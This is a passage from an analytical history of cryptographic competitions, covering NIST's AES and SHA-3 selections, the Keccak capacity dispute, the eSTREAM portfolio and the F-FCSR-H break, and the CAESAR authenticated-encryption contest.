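The Belgian cryptographers Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen designed Rijndael. It treats the block as 16 bytes and begins by XORing them with key material. Each round replaces every byte using the S-box, moves the bytes around, mixes them in groups of four (except in the last round) and XORs in more key material. Serpent, by Ross Anderson, Eli Biham and Lars Knudsen, has many more rounds, but each is simpler and uses 16-entry S-boxes. Its designers believed that 16 rounds would withstand all known attacks, but used 32.

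Nechvatal and colleagues listed the attacks on both ciphers that researchers had published by 2000:

| | Rijndael | Serpent |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds with a 128-bit key | 10 | 32 |
| Most rounds attacked | 7 | 6 |
| Security margin in rounds | 3 | 26 |
| Rounds with a 256-bit key | 14 | 32 |
| Most rounds attacked | 9 | 9 |
| Security margin in rounds | 5 | 23 |
| NIST's description of the margin | "adequate" | "high" |

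Most of these attacks were far from practical. The one on seven rounds of Rijndael took 2¹²⁰ steps and required the encrypted forms of nearly all possible blocks. The nine-round attack on the 256-bit version also assumed that the victim used 256 different keys, related in a way the attacker chose. The attack on six rounds of Rijndael was feasible, however, requiring 2⁴⁴ steps and 26 billion chosen blocks. The margin for 128-bit keys is still three rounds, even after an AI system sped up the seven-round attacks in 2026.

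NIST gave good reasons for not simply preferring the cipher with the larger number. Counting rounds penalises designs that are easy to study, because more people attack them. Rijndael descended from an earlier cipher, Square, and its designers had published an attack on six rounds for others to build on. A round of Serpent also does less than a round of Rijndael. Bernstein allowed for this by estimating that, against today's attacks, Rijndael needs eight rounds for 128 bits of security and Serpent needs 12. Rijndael therefore has a quarter more rounds than it needs, while Serpent has more than two and a half times as many as it needs. By this measure, Serpent's lead is smaller than in the table but still large.

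Some commenters proposed giving Rijndael more rounds, for instance twice as many as anyone had attacked, or 14. The slowdown was known, since Rijndael already used 14 rounds with 256-bit keys and was 40 per cent slower with them. NIST declined, arguing that commenters disagreed about how many rounds to add and to which ciphers, that researchers would have to repeat or estimate all the performance tests, and that the designers had not asked for a change.

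NIST then judged that all five finalists offered adequate security, while admitting that the level of security of any unbroken cipher was "largely guesswork". NIST had put security first in that no cipher could win without enough of it, but at this stage having much more than enough helped a cipher little. NIST had given extra security more weight in the first round, when it promoted Serpent ahead of some faster candidates.

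### How fast each cipher was

A cipher's speed depends on the machine, the program and how it is measured, and the published figures differed widely. Biham, a designer of Serpent, reported that a Pentium processor took 1,276 cycles to encrypt a block with Rijndael and 1,800 with Serpent. The Twofish team reduced Rijndael to 320 cycles on the same type of processor and estimated 1,100 for Serpent. The programmer Dag Arne Osvik then wrote a version of Serpent that took 800.

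The results were different in hardware, where Serpent did best on pipelined chips. These chips work on many blocks at once, each at a different stage, which is possible only in modes of operation where no block has to wait for the result of the previous one.

| Test | Rijndael | Serpent | Faster cipher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentium, Biham's figures | 1,276 cycles | 1,800 cycles | Rijndael, by 1.4 times |
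| Pentium, best programs | 320 cycles | 800 cycles | Rijndael, by 2.5 times |
| Smart card | 25,000 cycles | 71,000 cycles | Rijndael, by 2.8 times |
| NSA chip simulation, basic design | 443 Mbit/s | 202 Mbit/s | Rijndael, by 2.2 times |
| NSA chip simulation, pipelined | 5,163 Mbit/s | 8,030 Mbit/s | Serpent, by 1.6 times |

NIST ran its own software tests on code that the competitors had supplied before the contest began. On a Pentium Pro, NIST measured 809 cycles for Rijndael, while the Twofish team measured 291. NIST also ranked CRYPTON, which did not reach the final, as the fastest candidate. It left the fastest Serpent programs out of its comparison tables because their programmers had used computer searches, one lasting 1,000 hours, to find the best sequence of instructions. NIST considered it unfair to compare these programs with ciphers on which nobody had spent such effort.

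Bernstein objected that this rule misrepresents what users get. Once a cipher becomes a standard, programmers optimise it for every common processor, and software libraries pick the fastest version. The widely used OpenSSL library contains 26 implementations of AES. A search of 1,000 computer-hours would keep a few dozen computers busy for a day, which is very little computing time for a cipher that the whole internet will use. Few people optimise all the candidates during a contest, so a cipher can lose because nobody has yet found the best way to program it.

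He was right about the method, but the omitted programs would not have put Serpent ahead in software, because the best code for both ciphers increased Rijndael's relative lead. Serpent's speed can still be defended on the grounds that the gap was tolerable, or that a fair comparison would first equalise the security margins. A 133 MHz Pentium could encrypt 2.7 megabytes a second with Serpent, at 800 cycles a block, and 6.7 with Rijndael, and most home users in 2000 had modems several hundred times slower than either. To compare the ciphers at equal margins, Bernstein counted the elementary bit operations that a chip would need. The full versions both needed roughly 200 operations per bit, but at the minimum number of rounds Serpent needed about 75 and Rijndael about 160. NIST had rejected comparisons of this kind in the first round of the competition because they dealt with ciphers that nobody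 had submitted, and because the minimum numbers were partly guesses.

### NIST's reasons

NIST considered giving each cipher a numerical score but decided against it, because commenters did not agree on the weights and a formula that NIST drew up without public discussion would have looked unfair. Instead, its team read everything and reached an overall judgement. Foti (2000), a NIST official, counted more than 160 comments and papers on the finalists, over 800 pages in all.

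NIST also decided to choose a single winner and no reserve. Some commenters wanted a second cipher ready in case someone broke the first. Most people at the New York conference preferred a single cipher, largely because manufacturers expected customers to make them implement every cipher NIST chose.

In its final report, NIST conceded that none of the finalists was outstandingly better than the others and that any of them could serve as AES. It chose Rijndael for its consistently good performance in hardware and software, on both large and small machines, and for its ability to switch keys quickly. On the smart card in the table, Rijndael needed 66 bytes of working memory and 35,000 cycles to prepare a key and encrypt a block, while Serpent needed 164 bytes and 219,000 cycles. NIST also considered Rijndael among the easiest ciphers to protect against attackers who measure a device's timing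 or power consumption. It criticized Serpent's performance but had no comparable complaint about its security.

### Whether speed contests reward thin margins

Bernstein thought the result illustrated a general danger of judging ciphers on speed. Removing rounds or shortening keys makes almost any algorithm faster, so a contest judged only on speed favours the weakest entry. Organisers guard against this by setting a minimum level of security, but nobody can measure that level reliably, and a designer who goes far above it loses speed and gains little. Such results also influence later designers. Bernstein wrote that when he designed his cipher Salsa20, he knew what had happened to Serpent and did not want to go beyond 20 rounds, which he was confident was already far more than anyone could break.

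He also gave the best argument for the other side, that the greatest risk in cryptography is people not using it. This happened on Android phones for which even AES was too slow. If a slower standard leaves more data unencrypted, its wider security margin may protect fewer people.

Both arguments depend on facts that nobody had established in 2000. The first assumes that faster designs are more likely to break. In this competition the five broken candidates were among the slowest, which shows at least that a slow cipher need not have a wide margin. The second argument holds only if the speed difference between the finalists would have changed what people encrypted, and NIST compared speeds without asking how much speed users needed. No attack on Rijndael's full ten rounds has since come close to being practical, so as far as the public knows its thinner margin has not yet harmed anyone, though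 NIST could not have been sure of that when it chose.

### What the analysis missed

The competition's clearest technical mistake was to class table lookups as "not vulnerable to timing attacks", as Nechvatal and colleagues did in their final report. Rijndael's designers had made the same claim. It holds for a simple processor that takes equally long to read any part of its memory, as many smart cards do. But larger processors keep recently used data in a small, fast memory called a cache and take longer to fetch anything else.

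The fast AES programs of the time used lookup tables. In the first round, they looked up 16 entries, each at a position given by one byte of the message XORed with one byte of the key. An attacker who knows the message and can tell from the timing which part of a table the program read can work back to the key. A typical cache loads 64 bytes at a time, or 16 four-byte table entries, so learning which group of 16 the program used reveals four of the eight bits in that key byte. Over all 16 bytes, this gives half of a 128-bit key, and the second-round lookups can supply the rest.

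Bernstein refuted the claim in 2005, when he recovered an AES key from a server by timing its replies over a network. The same year, Osvik, Adi Shamir and Eran Tromer recovered keys by running a second program on the same computer. Extra rounds offer no protection, because the first two rounds already leak the key. According to Bernstein, the problem was still causing security failures almost two decades later.

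The mistake also favoured the winner. NIST had listed resistance to timing attacks among its reasons for choosing Rijndael, and many of the speed figures that helped Rijndael came from programs that used tables. Programmers can write AES without tables, but on the processors of that period the result was usually slower. The fast versions of Serpent used logical instructions on whole words instead of tables, so they did not have this leak, yet NIST had put both ciphers in the same, safest class.

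Hundreds of specialists had taken part in the competition, and the rival teams would have gained from exposing the error before the decision. But most of them were looking for mathematical weaknesses, and the formal definition of a break does not cover how long a computer takes to run the cipher, so timing received very little attention.

Some experts thought too little work had been done even on the mathematical questions. Bernstein quoted comments that NESSIE, a project of European cryptographers, submitted during the competition. They described the work on the security of the five finalists as "very limited", certainly compared with the 17 man-years IBM had spent on DES. The public had nine months to study the finalists, and NIST announced its choice less than five months later. Some of this time was spent on performance, which took up much of the New York conference.

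The complaint was reasonable. Researchers have since studied AES for far longer than that, which has removed much of the doubt about the cipher itself. But they studied it because Rijndael had won, and nobody has given Serpent or Twofish nearly as much attention. The later work therefore supports confidence in AES but does not show that NIST ranked the finalists correctly.

### Why the result gained acceptance

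NIST's choice matched the opinion of the people best able to criticise it. At the New York conference, those present again voted on the finalists. The figures below come from Wikipedia by way of a mailing-list post, *AES cryptosystem contenders... a look back*:

| Finalist | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Rijndael | 86 | 10 |
| Serpent | 59 | 7 |
| Twofish | 31 | 21 |
| RC6 | 23 | 37 |
| MARS | 13 | 84 |

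Rijndael and Serpent were each approved by about 89 per cent of the people who expressed a view on them, but more people expressed a view on Rijndael. If NIST had chosen MARS, IBM's entry, it would have had to justify the choice to cryptographers who opposed it.

The losing teams did not dispute the outcome. Even before the decision, according to Smid, the finalists' designers tended to think all five ciphers were probably strong enough. They had also had every chance to argue. The Twofish designers and two collaborators dated their last paper on the selection 15 May, the day comments closed (Schneier, Kelsey and colleagues, 2000). After NIST announced the winner, Bruce Schneier wrote in his newsletter that he had nothing but good things to say about NIST and the process. He expected somebody to publish a theoretical attack on Rijndael within five years, but did not believe anyone would ever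 be able to read the traffic it protected. His opinion carried weight because he had lost the competition and had helped find some of the best attacks on Rijndael.

The winners' nationality also helped. Three of the five finalists came from American companies, but NIST chose a design by two Belgians. This made it hard to accuse the agency of favouring its own industry, or to suppose that the NSA had shaped the cipher as it had shaped DES. A foreign bank still could not check the mathematics, but it could see that cryptographers from its own part of the world had helped set the rules, attacked the candidates and read NIST's reasons. By 2020 NIST's testing programme had validated more than 5,700 implementations of AES.

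## SHA-3: what a competition certifies, and what happens when the result is changed

The AES competition had gone so well that cryptographers asked NIST for another a few years later, when their hash functions began to fail.

### The collisions of 2004 and 2005

Ronald Rivest published the hash function MD5 in 1992 as a stronger version of his own MD4. Researchers soon found theoretical weaknesses in it, but it spread anyway. The other common function was SHA-1, an NSA design from 1995 that NIST had made a government standard. John Kelsey, who had helped design Twofish and later joined NIST, described the mood of early 2004 as "we thought we knew what we were doing" (*SHA3 Past, Present, and Future*, 2013).

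At the Crypto conference in August 2004, twelve years after MD5 appeared, Xiaoyun Wang presented collisions for MD5, MD4 and several other functions. In 2005 she and her colleagues described an attack that would find a SHA-1 collision in about 2⁶⁹ steps, instead of the 2⁸⁰ expected for a 160-bit digest. The attack was theoretical, and nobody produced an actual SHA-1 collision until 2017. Collisions are most dangerous for digital signatures, because a signing program signs only the document's digest. A fraudster who has prepared two contracts with the same digest can ask a victim to sign the harmless one, then attach the signature to the other.

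At the same conference, Antoine Joux exposed a weakness in Merkle–Damgård, the structure that all these functions shared. Such a function cuts the message into blocks and mixes them one after another into a running state, and the final state is the digest. An attacker who finds two blocks that lead to the same state can continue from there and find a second pair, then a third. Since he can use either block at each step, three pairs give him eight messages with the same digest. Thirty pairs give him about a billion, for only 30 times the work of finding one pair. People who had joined the digests of two different functions for extra safety had therefore gained much less than they thought.

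NIST already had a replacement for SHA-1, called SHA-2, and was urging agencies to switch to it. SHA-2, another NSA design, dates from 2001 and has longer digests. No one had broken it, but it had the same overall structure as the broken functions and used similar operations, and nobody could explain why the new attacks would not extend to it.

### From 64 entries to one

NIST held workshops in 2005 and 2006, published draft requirements for comment in January 2007, and opened the competition that November. Entries had to offer digests of 224, 256, 384 and 512 bits, so that programmers could substitute them for SHA-2. For a digest of *n* bits, finding a collision had to take about 2^(n/2) steps and finding a preimage about 2^n, the same as by brute force. NIST also asked for an adjustable parameter that would trade speed against security.

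By the October 2008 deadline, NIST had received 64 entries, three times as many as for AES. It accepted 51 of them that December. Bernstein noted that eight of the 13 rejected entries have never become public. Attackers broke or damaged many of the others within months, and NIST cut the field to 14 in July 2009 and to five in December 2010. The later cuts were harder because many of the published results concerned odd statistical properties with no evident bearing on security.

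Nobody broke any of the five finalists. Chang, Perlner and colleagues (2012), in *Third-Round Report of the SHA-3 Cryptographic Hash Algorithm Competition*, compared them by the furthest-reaching attacks related to collisions:

| Function | Rounds attacked | Share of rounds | Target | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keccak | 5 of 24 | 21% | whole function | carried out |
| BLAKE | 4 of 14 | 29% | component | 2²¹ |
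| Skein | 32 of 72 | 44% | component | 2¹⁰⁵ |
| Grøstl | 6 of 10 | 60% | component | 2¹²⁰ |
| JH | 26 of 42 | 62% | component | 2¹¹² |
| SHA-2, for comparison | 24 of 64 | 38% | whole function | carried out |

These attacks are not equivalent. The attack on Keccak found only a near collision, meaning two digests that differ in a few bits. The attacks on components gave the attacker more control than the full hash function allows. NIST's team also judged that Keccak had received less thorough cryptanalysis than BLAKE, Grøstl or Skein, which made its large security margin harder to interpret.

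NIST chose Keccak on 2 October 2012. Its designers were Guido Bertoni, Joan Daemen, Michaël Peeters and Gilles Van Assche, and Daemen had also co-designed AES. NIST considered all five finalists acceptable and admitted that none was a compelling improvement on SHA-2. BLAKE and Skein were very fast in software, but they combined additions, rotations and XORs much as SHA-2 does, so a future attack on SHA-2 seemed more likely to work on them too. Keccak is built differently, and it was by far the most efficient finalist in hardware. NIST accepted a newer and less well understood kind of design to reduce the risk that both standards would be broken at once. The choice was also popular. According to Cryptography Engineering's *long live sha3* (2012), when NIST asked people at the last conference to hum for the functions they liked, Keccak received the most hums, ahead of BLAKE.

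### The sponge and its capacity

Keccak's main part is a permutation that scrambles a state of 1,600 bits in 24 rounds. It has no key, and anyone can run it forwards or backwards. Keccak turns it into a hash function with the sponge construction, which divides the state into two parts. *The Keccak SHA-3 submission* (Keccak Team, 2011) calls their sizes the rate, *r*, and the capacity, *c*, so *r* + *c* = 1,600.

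To absorb the message, the function cuts it into blocks of *r* bits, XORs each block into the rate part of the state, and applies the permutation after each one. It then squeezes out the digest by reading bits from the rate part, applying the permutation again if it needs more. The function never puts message bits directly into the capacity part or outputs bits directly from it.

An attacker therefore controls the rate part but not the capacity part. To find a collision, he absorbs many different first blocks and compares the capacity parts of the resulting states. There are 2^c possible capacity values, so two will probably match after about 2^(c/2) attempts. He can then choose second blocks that cancel the difference between the rate parts. This makes the two states identical, so the digests are identical too, whatever their length.

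To find a preimage, the attacker absorbs about 2^(c/2) different first blocks, where c is the capacity in bits, and lists the resulting states. He also takes about 2^(c/2) final states that would give the digest he wants, runs the permutation backwards from each, and lists those results. When a state from the first list matches one from the second in the capacity part, he picks the block that converts the first state's rate part into the second's.

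Both attacks treat the permutation as a black box, so adding rounds does not prevent them. A proof also shows that if the permutation has no weakness of its own, no attack is substantially faster than the best of these attacks and brute force. A collision therefore takes the smaller of 2^(n/2) and 2^(c/2) steps, and a preimage the smaller of 2^n and 2^(c/2). To reach the 2^n steps that NIST had required for preimages, the designers had to make the capacity twice the digest length.

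Capacity costs speed, because every bit of it is a bit less of message absorbed per permutation. In 2013 NIST proposed to halve it for the two main versions:

| Version | Capacity | Rate | Collision | Preimage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHA3-256, as submitted | 512 | 1,088 | 2¹²⁸ | 2²⁵⁶ |
| SHA3-256, as proposed | 256 | 1,344 | 2¹²⁸ | 2¹²⁸ |
| SHA3-512, as submitted | 1,024 | 576 | 2²⁵⁶ | 2⁵¹² |
| SHA3-512, as proposed | 512 | 1,088 | 2²⁵⁶ | 2²⁵⁶ |

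On long messages, the change would have made SHA3-256 about 24 per cent faster and SHA3-512 about 89 per cent faster. It would not have made collisions easier to find, and finding them was already the easier of the two attacks on the submitted versions.

### A change after the result

The proposal came out of a visit by Keccak's designers to NIST in February 2013. Kelsey presented it at a conference later that month, NIST posted it to the competition's mailing list, and its staff repeated it at several meetings up to August. Kelsey called it "a pretty big change from the submission" in his slides, but for months hardly anyone commented.

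Then, in early September, newspapers used documents from Edward Snowden to report that the NSA had been working to weaken encryption standards. Cryptographers looked at the proposal again and saw a government agency lowering the security figures of an algorithm that had already won. Hall (2013), in *What the heck is going on with NIST’s cryptographic standard, SHA-3?*, collected the objections for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group. A week later, Schneier (2013), in *Will Keccak = SHA-3?*, urged NIST to standardise Keccak exactly as submitted. Bruce Schneier had co-designed Skein, one of the losing finalists.

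### The technical case for the change

The Keccak Team replied in *Yes, this is Keccak!* (2013) that anyone could reproduce the proposed standard's outputs with the code the team had published in January 2011, so NIST could not have altered the algorithm's internals. Their submission had described the capacity as a setting for users to choose, with a security claim for every value. They had doubled the capacity only to avoid disqualification.

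They also thought the extra preimage resistance was wasted, because a system is only as strong as its weakest part and SHA3-512 allows collisions after 2²⁵⁶ steps whatever its capacity. Matching even that level with RSA, a common public-key scheme, would require keys of 15,360 bits, and no standard key size matches 2⁵¹². Kelsey (2013), in *please dont weaken pre-image resistance of SHA3*, made a similar point about the smaller version. He argued that an attacker who cannot perform 2¹²⁸ steps can do no more to a sponge with a capacity of 256 bits than to one with 512.

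Some critics worried about an attacker who has a long list of digests and needs a preimage of any one of them. If the digest were only 128 bits, a list of a billion would make the search a billion times shorter. But the proposed SHA3-256 still had a 256-bit digest, so even with such a list, guessing would take about 2²²⁶ attempts and the shortcut through the capacity about 2¹²⁸. Others wanted a higher nominal security level as a reserve against better attacks. The designers answered that the rounds served this purpose, and attacks had reached four or five of the 24.

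### The case against it

Hall feared that NIST had changed the algorithm's internals and so made the competition's cryptanalysis irrelevant, and he noted that the teams who had done that work were no longer available to repeat it. NIST had made no such changes. Schneier had made the same mistake and corrected it within days. A weaker version of Hall's argument is valid, because a smaller capacity gives the attacker direct control of 1,344 bits of the state instead of 1,088, which could help attacks on the permutation reach a little further. This was a small worry because the permutation had about 19 rounds to spare.

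The objections about fairness were stronger. Every team had designed its entry to meet the preimage requirement, and some might have submitted a faster one without it. Peter Fairbrother (2013) complained in *Sha3* that a competition should select one particular function, whereas Keccak's designers seemed to regard their entry as a way of making functions, some far too weak. The designers conceded that the name could also cause confusion, since people who replaced SHA-256 with SHA3-256 would expect to keep its 2²⁵⁶ preimage resistance. Hall doubted in any case that many users needed a faster hash function, since most of the inputs they hash are short.

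The most persuasive critics worried about how the proposal would look and did not think it was dangerous. Schneier wrote that it offered a better balance of security and speed, and that he did not believe the NSA had suggested it. His problem with it "isn't cryptographic, it's perceptual". Wilcox-OHearn (2013), in *my comment to NIST about reducing capacity in SHA-3*, likewise trusted a capacity of 256 bits but told NIST that Caesar's wife must be above suspicion. He thought that if NIST had to persuade people that it had not weakened the standard, it might already have lost.

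The defenders had the stronger argument about the algorithm's strength. The sponge proof and the attacks on the permutation are evidence about Keccak no matter who proposes which capacity, and they gave no reason to expect a practical attack on either version. Whether outsiders should accept the standard was a separate question. A bank with no cryptographers can check whether NIST published the winning function, but it cannot judge whether a late change is harmless. If it accepts harmless changes on NIST's word, it will accept harmful ones too. A rule against altering the winner is useful to such a bank even when the rule blocks an improvement.

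### The withdrawal

On 30 September 2013, the Keccak Team offered a compromise in *A concrete proposal*. It would have set the capacity at 512 bits for all four digest lengths, restoring full preimage resistance for SHA3-256 but not for SHA3-512. The team still thought NIST's plan was technically fine, but gave public acceptance as a reason to change it. NIST could not respond because the US government shut down on 1 October for lack of funding.

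Two weeks later Kelsey, who was not allowed to work, wrote to another mailing list in a personal capacity. He said opposition had been overwhelming in the previous three weeks, though he found the technical arguments unconvincing. Even so, he saw "pretty much zero chance" that NIST would issue a standard that made most cryptographers uncomfortable. On 1 November he announced that NIST would return to the original capacities. In *The new SHA-3 is the old SHA-3*, Heimes (2013) passed the news on to Python's developers, who could now keep SHA-3 in their next release.

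NIST had restored confidence, but the resulting function was slower. Bernstein called the 2⁵¹² preimage level useless and blamed it for complaints about speed and for delays in adoption. He counted those delays as a security failure wherever people used something weak instead. The mistake was in the 2007 requirements. NIST had opened these to public comment before the competition, but once designers had built 64 entries around them, NIST could no longer correct them without seeming to change the rules.

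The smaller capacity reached the standard anyway. NIST included two functions that produce output of any length, SHAKE128 and SHAKE256, alongside the four fixed-length ones, and gave them capacities of 256 and 512 bits. Each name includes the function's security level, so users who want more speed can have it without overestimating the security.

### Whether anyone needed it

According to NIST's *SHA-3 Standardization*, the agency published a draft in May 2014, took comments for 90 days, and issued the final standard, FIPS 202, on 5 August 2015. The final standard came 34 months after NIST chose Keccak, compared with 13 months after selection for AES.

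By then the original reason for the competition had faded, because the attacks of 2005 had never extended to SHA-2. In ImperialViolet's *Maybe Skip SHA-3* (2017), the software engineer Adam Langley advised against using the new standard. He argued that each additional algorithm needs its own optimised code and testing, and that SHA-3 was slower than SHA-2, which was already slow. He also saw no need for a backup, since SHA-256 and SHA-512 have different cores and most systems already support both. He thought the competition had made SHA-3 unnecessary, because it produced several apparently secure functions and so proved that cryptographers knew how to build them.

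Keccak's designers disputed that it was slow. The Keccak Team's *Is SHA-3 slow?* (2017) put SHA-3's throughput per unit of chip area at about ten times that of SHA-2, and said it used much less energy per bit. They also argued that people should prefer SHA-3 because its design process had been open. Langley was talking mainly about software, where most programmers would notice the difference in speed. He also observed that the designers were by then promoting KangarooTwelve, a faster relative of SHA-3.

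His advice was reasonable in 2017, but NIST did not know in 2007 what he knew. If it had waited for someone to break SHA-2 and then followed the same timetable, users would have spent nearly eight years without a standard replacement. SHA-256 and SHA-512 are also too closely related for either to be a good backup for the other, since a new method of attack on one might well work on both. But having a replacement ready doesn't guarantee a quick change. SHA-2 was available before anyone attacked SHA-1, yet NIST plans to end the last approved uses of SHA-1 by 31 December 2030, 25 years after Wang's attack.

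## eSTREAM and CAESAR: competitions run by researchers

NIST's competitions produced standards that US federal agencies had to follow. Academic cryptographers have also run competitions, but they had no authority to impose the results, so any trust in those results had to come from the process and the people involved.

### NESSIE and the missing stream cipher

From 2000 to 2003 the European Commission paid for NESSIE, a project in which six universities and Siemens evaluated cryptographic algorithms. Preneel, Biryukov and colleagues (2004), in *Final report of European project number IST-1999-12324*, wrote that no government would adopt the results. They hoped that standards bodies would, since those bodies usually lacked the resources to evaluate security themselves. The project received 39 algorithms, six of them stream ciphers.

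A stream cipher stretches a short key and a message number into a long string of random-looking bits, called the keystream, and XORs it with the message. In effect, it imitates the one-time pad with a key short enough to be practical. A block cipher such as AES can do the same job by encrypting 1, 2, 3 and so on and using the results as keystream, so a dedicated stream cipher is worth having only if it is faster or fits on a smaller chip. Widely used stream ciphers had a poor record. Hell and Johansson wrote in *Breaking the F-FCSR-H Stream Cipher in Real Time* that those in GSM phones, early Wi-Fi and Bluetooth all had more or less serious weaknesses.

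NESSIE's researchers kept four of the six stream ciphers for a second phase. In February 2003 they recommended 17 algorithms, none of them a stream cipher. The gap probably helped the project's credibility by showing that the evaluators would rather choose nothing than approve a weak design.

### eSTREAM

In 2004 ECRYPT, a research network funded by the European Union, issued a new call for stream ciphers, named eSTREAM. It asked for ciphers with 128-bit keys that encrypted faster than AES in software, and ciphers with 80-bit keys that outperformed AES on very small chips. About 100 cryptographers submitted 34 designs, compared with 50 cryptographers in the AES competition. They took part without needing the prospect of a government standard. As Bernstein pointed out, academic cryptographers are paid mainly to produce papers, and a competition lets them write about their own designs and their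 attacks on others.

The organisers cut the field to 27 in 2006 and 16 in 2007, and named a portfolio of eight in April 2008. Christophe De Cannière, a member of the eSTREAM committee, published a testing program that anyone could run, so a designer could change the number of rounds and measure the new speed straight away. This removed one of NIST's reasons for not adding rounds to Rijndael, which was that the speed tests would have to be repeated.

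In *The eSTREAM Portfolio*, Babbage, De Cannière and colleagues (2008) explained in a paragraph each why they had accepted or rejected the 16 finalists. They accepted Grain, a cipher for small chips, while admitting that its security margin was "in truth, very tight". They also reported that attendees at the project's last workshop had rated every finalist from −5 to +5. The committee had made its own assessment, but its eight choices were the four ciphers of each type that attendees had rated highest.

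The committee did not call these ciphers winners. It described them all as relatively immature, promised to revise the list, and left others to decide when a cipher was ready for use. In *The eSTREAM Portfolio*, a talk on the results, Preneel explained that the project lacked NIST's resources and was promoting research, whereas NIST was setting standards meant to last for decades.

### The break of F-FCSR-H

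The first revision came less than five months later, after Martin Hell and Thomas Johansson found a practical break of F-FCSR-H, one of the four ciphers for small chips. Both had helped design Grain, a rival of the same type, and Johansson also sat on the committee that had selected F-FCSR-H.

F-FCSR-H has a 160-bit register. At each step, the cipher shifts the register by one place and adds the bit that drops out, called the feedback bit, back in at many places. At 82 of these places, the addition can leave a carry for the next step. The cipher then outputs one byte, each bit of which is the XOR of certain register bits. Since XOR is linear, only the carries prevent an attacker from finding the register's contents by solving linear equations.

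Each new carry is 1 if at least two of the register bit, the feedback bit and the old carry are 1. When the feedback bit is 0, a carry of 0 stays 0, and a carry of 1 becomes 0 about half the time. All 82 carries share the same feedback bit, so every 0 roughly halves the number of carries that are still 1. After about seven zeros in a row, almost all the carries are 0. One always remains 1, but the attacker knows which and can allow for it. If the zeros continue for another 19 steps, the cipher outputs 20 bytes while behaving linearly, which gives the attacker 160 linear equations for the 160 unknown bits of the register.

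A run of 26 zeros should occur about once in 67 million steps, so an attacker can wait for one. With some refinements, Hell and Johansson needed about 14 million bytes of keystream on average, which an attacker can get by XORing encrypted data with messages he already knows. The computation took seconds on one PC, and the attack succeeded on all 5,000 random keys tested. *Breaking the Stream Ciphers F-FCSR-H and F-FCSR-16 in Real Time* (Hell and Johansson, 2009), a later version of the paper, reports breaking a related cipher with only three million bytes.

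The attack needed no advanced theory or large computer. Anyone could have seen the carries disappear by running the cipher. Researchers had attacked earlier versions, and the designers had repaired the start-up procedure, but the core had not changed since 2005. In the second phase, eSTREAM's organisers asked cryptanalysts to concentrate on ten of the 27 designs, and F-FCSR-H was not one of them. The committee later counted the "lack of results against the cipher" in F-FCSR-H's favour, although this may only have reflected a lack of scrutiny.

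The review of F-FCSR-H ended too early, although the committee could not have known how much longer to wait. A delay between choosing an algorithm and using it gives some protection against this kind of mistake. AES and SHA-3 each took more than a year to go from selection to standard, so a break found after five months would have come before either became a standard. The eSTREAM committee's warnings gave similar protection by discouraging people from relying on the new ciphers at once. *The eSTREAM Portfolio (rev. 1)* (Babbage, De Cannière et al., September 2008) removed F-FCSR-H and kept the other seven ciphers. Four years after the original selection, *The eSTREAM Portfolio in 2012* (Cid, Robshaw et al., 2012) still described the seven as sound, but said it might be too early for most developers to use them on a large scale.

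### What CAESAR was for

Encryption hides a message but does not necessarily stop anyone from changing it. Suppose a stream cipher encrypts a payment order, and an attacker knows where the amount is. The digits 1 and 9 differ by one bit in the usual computer code for text. By flipping that bit in the encrypted message, the attacker can make a 1 decrypt as a 9 without the key. An authenticated cipher prevents this by adding a tag, a short string computed from the key and the whole message. The recipient's software recomputes the tag and rejects the message if the tags don't match. The tag can also cover data that has to stay readable, such as the address on a packet.

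Engineers had often got this wrong. WEP, the first encryption system for Wi-Fi, protected messages with a checksum that an attacker could correct after altering the text. According to Bernstein, who organised CAESAR, cryptographers wanted another competition when SHA-3 was nearly over, and they chose authenticated encryption because it was closer to what users need than a stream cipher or a hash function. No new attack prompted CAESAR, whereas Xiaoyun Wang's collisions had prompted SHA-3.

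Some experts doubted that ciphers were the problem. Bernstein's talk *Failures of secret-key cryptography* quoted a claim by Ian Grigg and Peter Gutmann that in 15 years nobody had lost money to an attack on a properly designed cryptosystem. Their claim excluded homemade designs, however. Without an authenticated cipher, a programmer has to combine a cipher and an authentication tag himself, so he is partly making his own design.

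Bernstein announced CAESAR in January 2013. It had no government mandate, though a NIST grant paid for some of the work. The aim was to find ciphers with advantages over AES-GCM, the usual way of turning AES into an authenticated cipher. By March 2014 designers had submitted 57 entries, of which Bernstein counted 56 as admitted. The committee reduced them to 29 in 2015, 15 in 2016 and seven in 2018, and chose a portfolio of six in February 2019. Designers withdrew nine entries, and the teams behind two others merged their ciphers into COLM. The competition took a year longer than planned because submitters and cryptanalysts asked for more time.

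Cryptographic competitions' *CAESAR submissions*, a page on the contest's website, lists the results under three uses:

| Use | Selected ciphers |
|---|---|
| Small devices | Ascon (first choice), ACORN (second choice) |
| High speed | AEGIS-128 and OCB, in no order |
| Defence in depth | Deoxys-II (first choice), COLM (second choice) |

Defence in depth here means limiting the damage when users make mistakes. AES-GCM requires a new message number for each message, and if a program repeats one, an attacker may be able to forge messages. The ciphers in the third group are meant to detect forgeries even when a number is repeated.

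As of January 2024, Bernstein knew of no public failure in any of the six ciphers. He was still uneasy about OCB, because researchers had broken one earlier version, and had broken another version when used with extremely short message numbers.

### A committee that did not explain itself

Bernstein's rules were strict about openness. The committee would base its decisions on published analyses, and submitters who disagreed with an analysis had to respond promptly and publicly. Anyone who lobbied committee members in private could expect to be disqualified. Submitters also had to explain their design choices and declare that they had not hidden any weaknesses.

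*CAESAR call for submissions, final* (Cryptographic competitions, 2014) stated that the committee would cite the analyses that led it to select a cipher but would add no comments of its own, and that nobody could appeal. Submitters had to accept that an excellent cipher might lose because too little analysis of it existed. Bernstein followed these terms when he announced the 15 third-round candidates in *end of CAESAR round 2* (2016), giving their names and a list of papers.

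He argued for this on the grounds that experts often recognise a dangerous structure in a cipher years before anyone can turn it into an attack, and a committee that only counts published breaks wastes that knowledge. But a rule excluding every cipher with a supposedly dangerous structure would encourage rivals to make superficial accusations. Bernstein therefore recruited leading cryptographers, 17 of whom stayed to the end, and let them use their judgement. He thought fewer would have agreed to serve if they had had to publish their opinions. An expert who believes that a cipher has a 60 per cent chance of being secure may not want to say so, because people will blame him if it breaks. Writing analyses would also have taken time from what Bernstein called the core job, "making judgment calls beyond published analyses".

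That phrase also shows a flaw in the rule, because a list of published analyses cannot fully explain the committee's decisions if its judgements went beyond them. The committee rejected only one of the seven finalists, MORUS, and the MORUS designers had no right to be told why.

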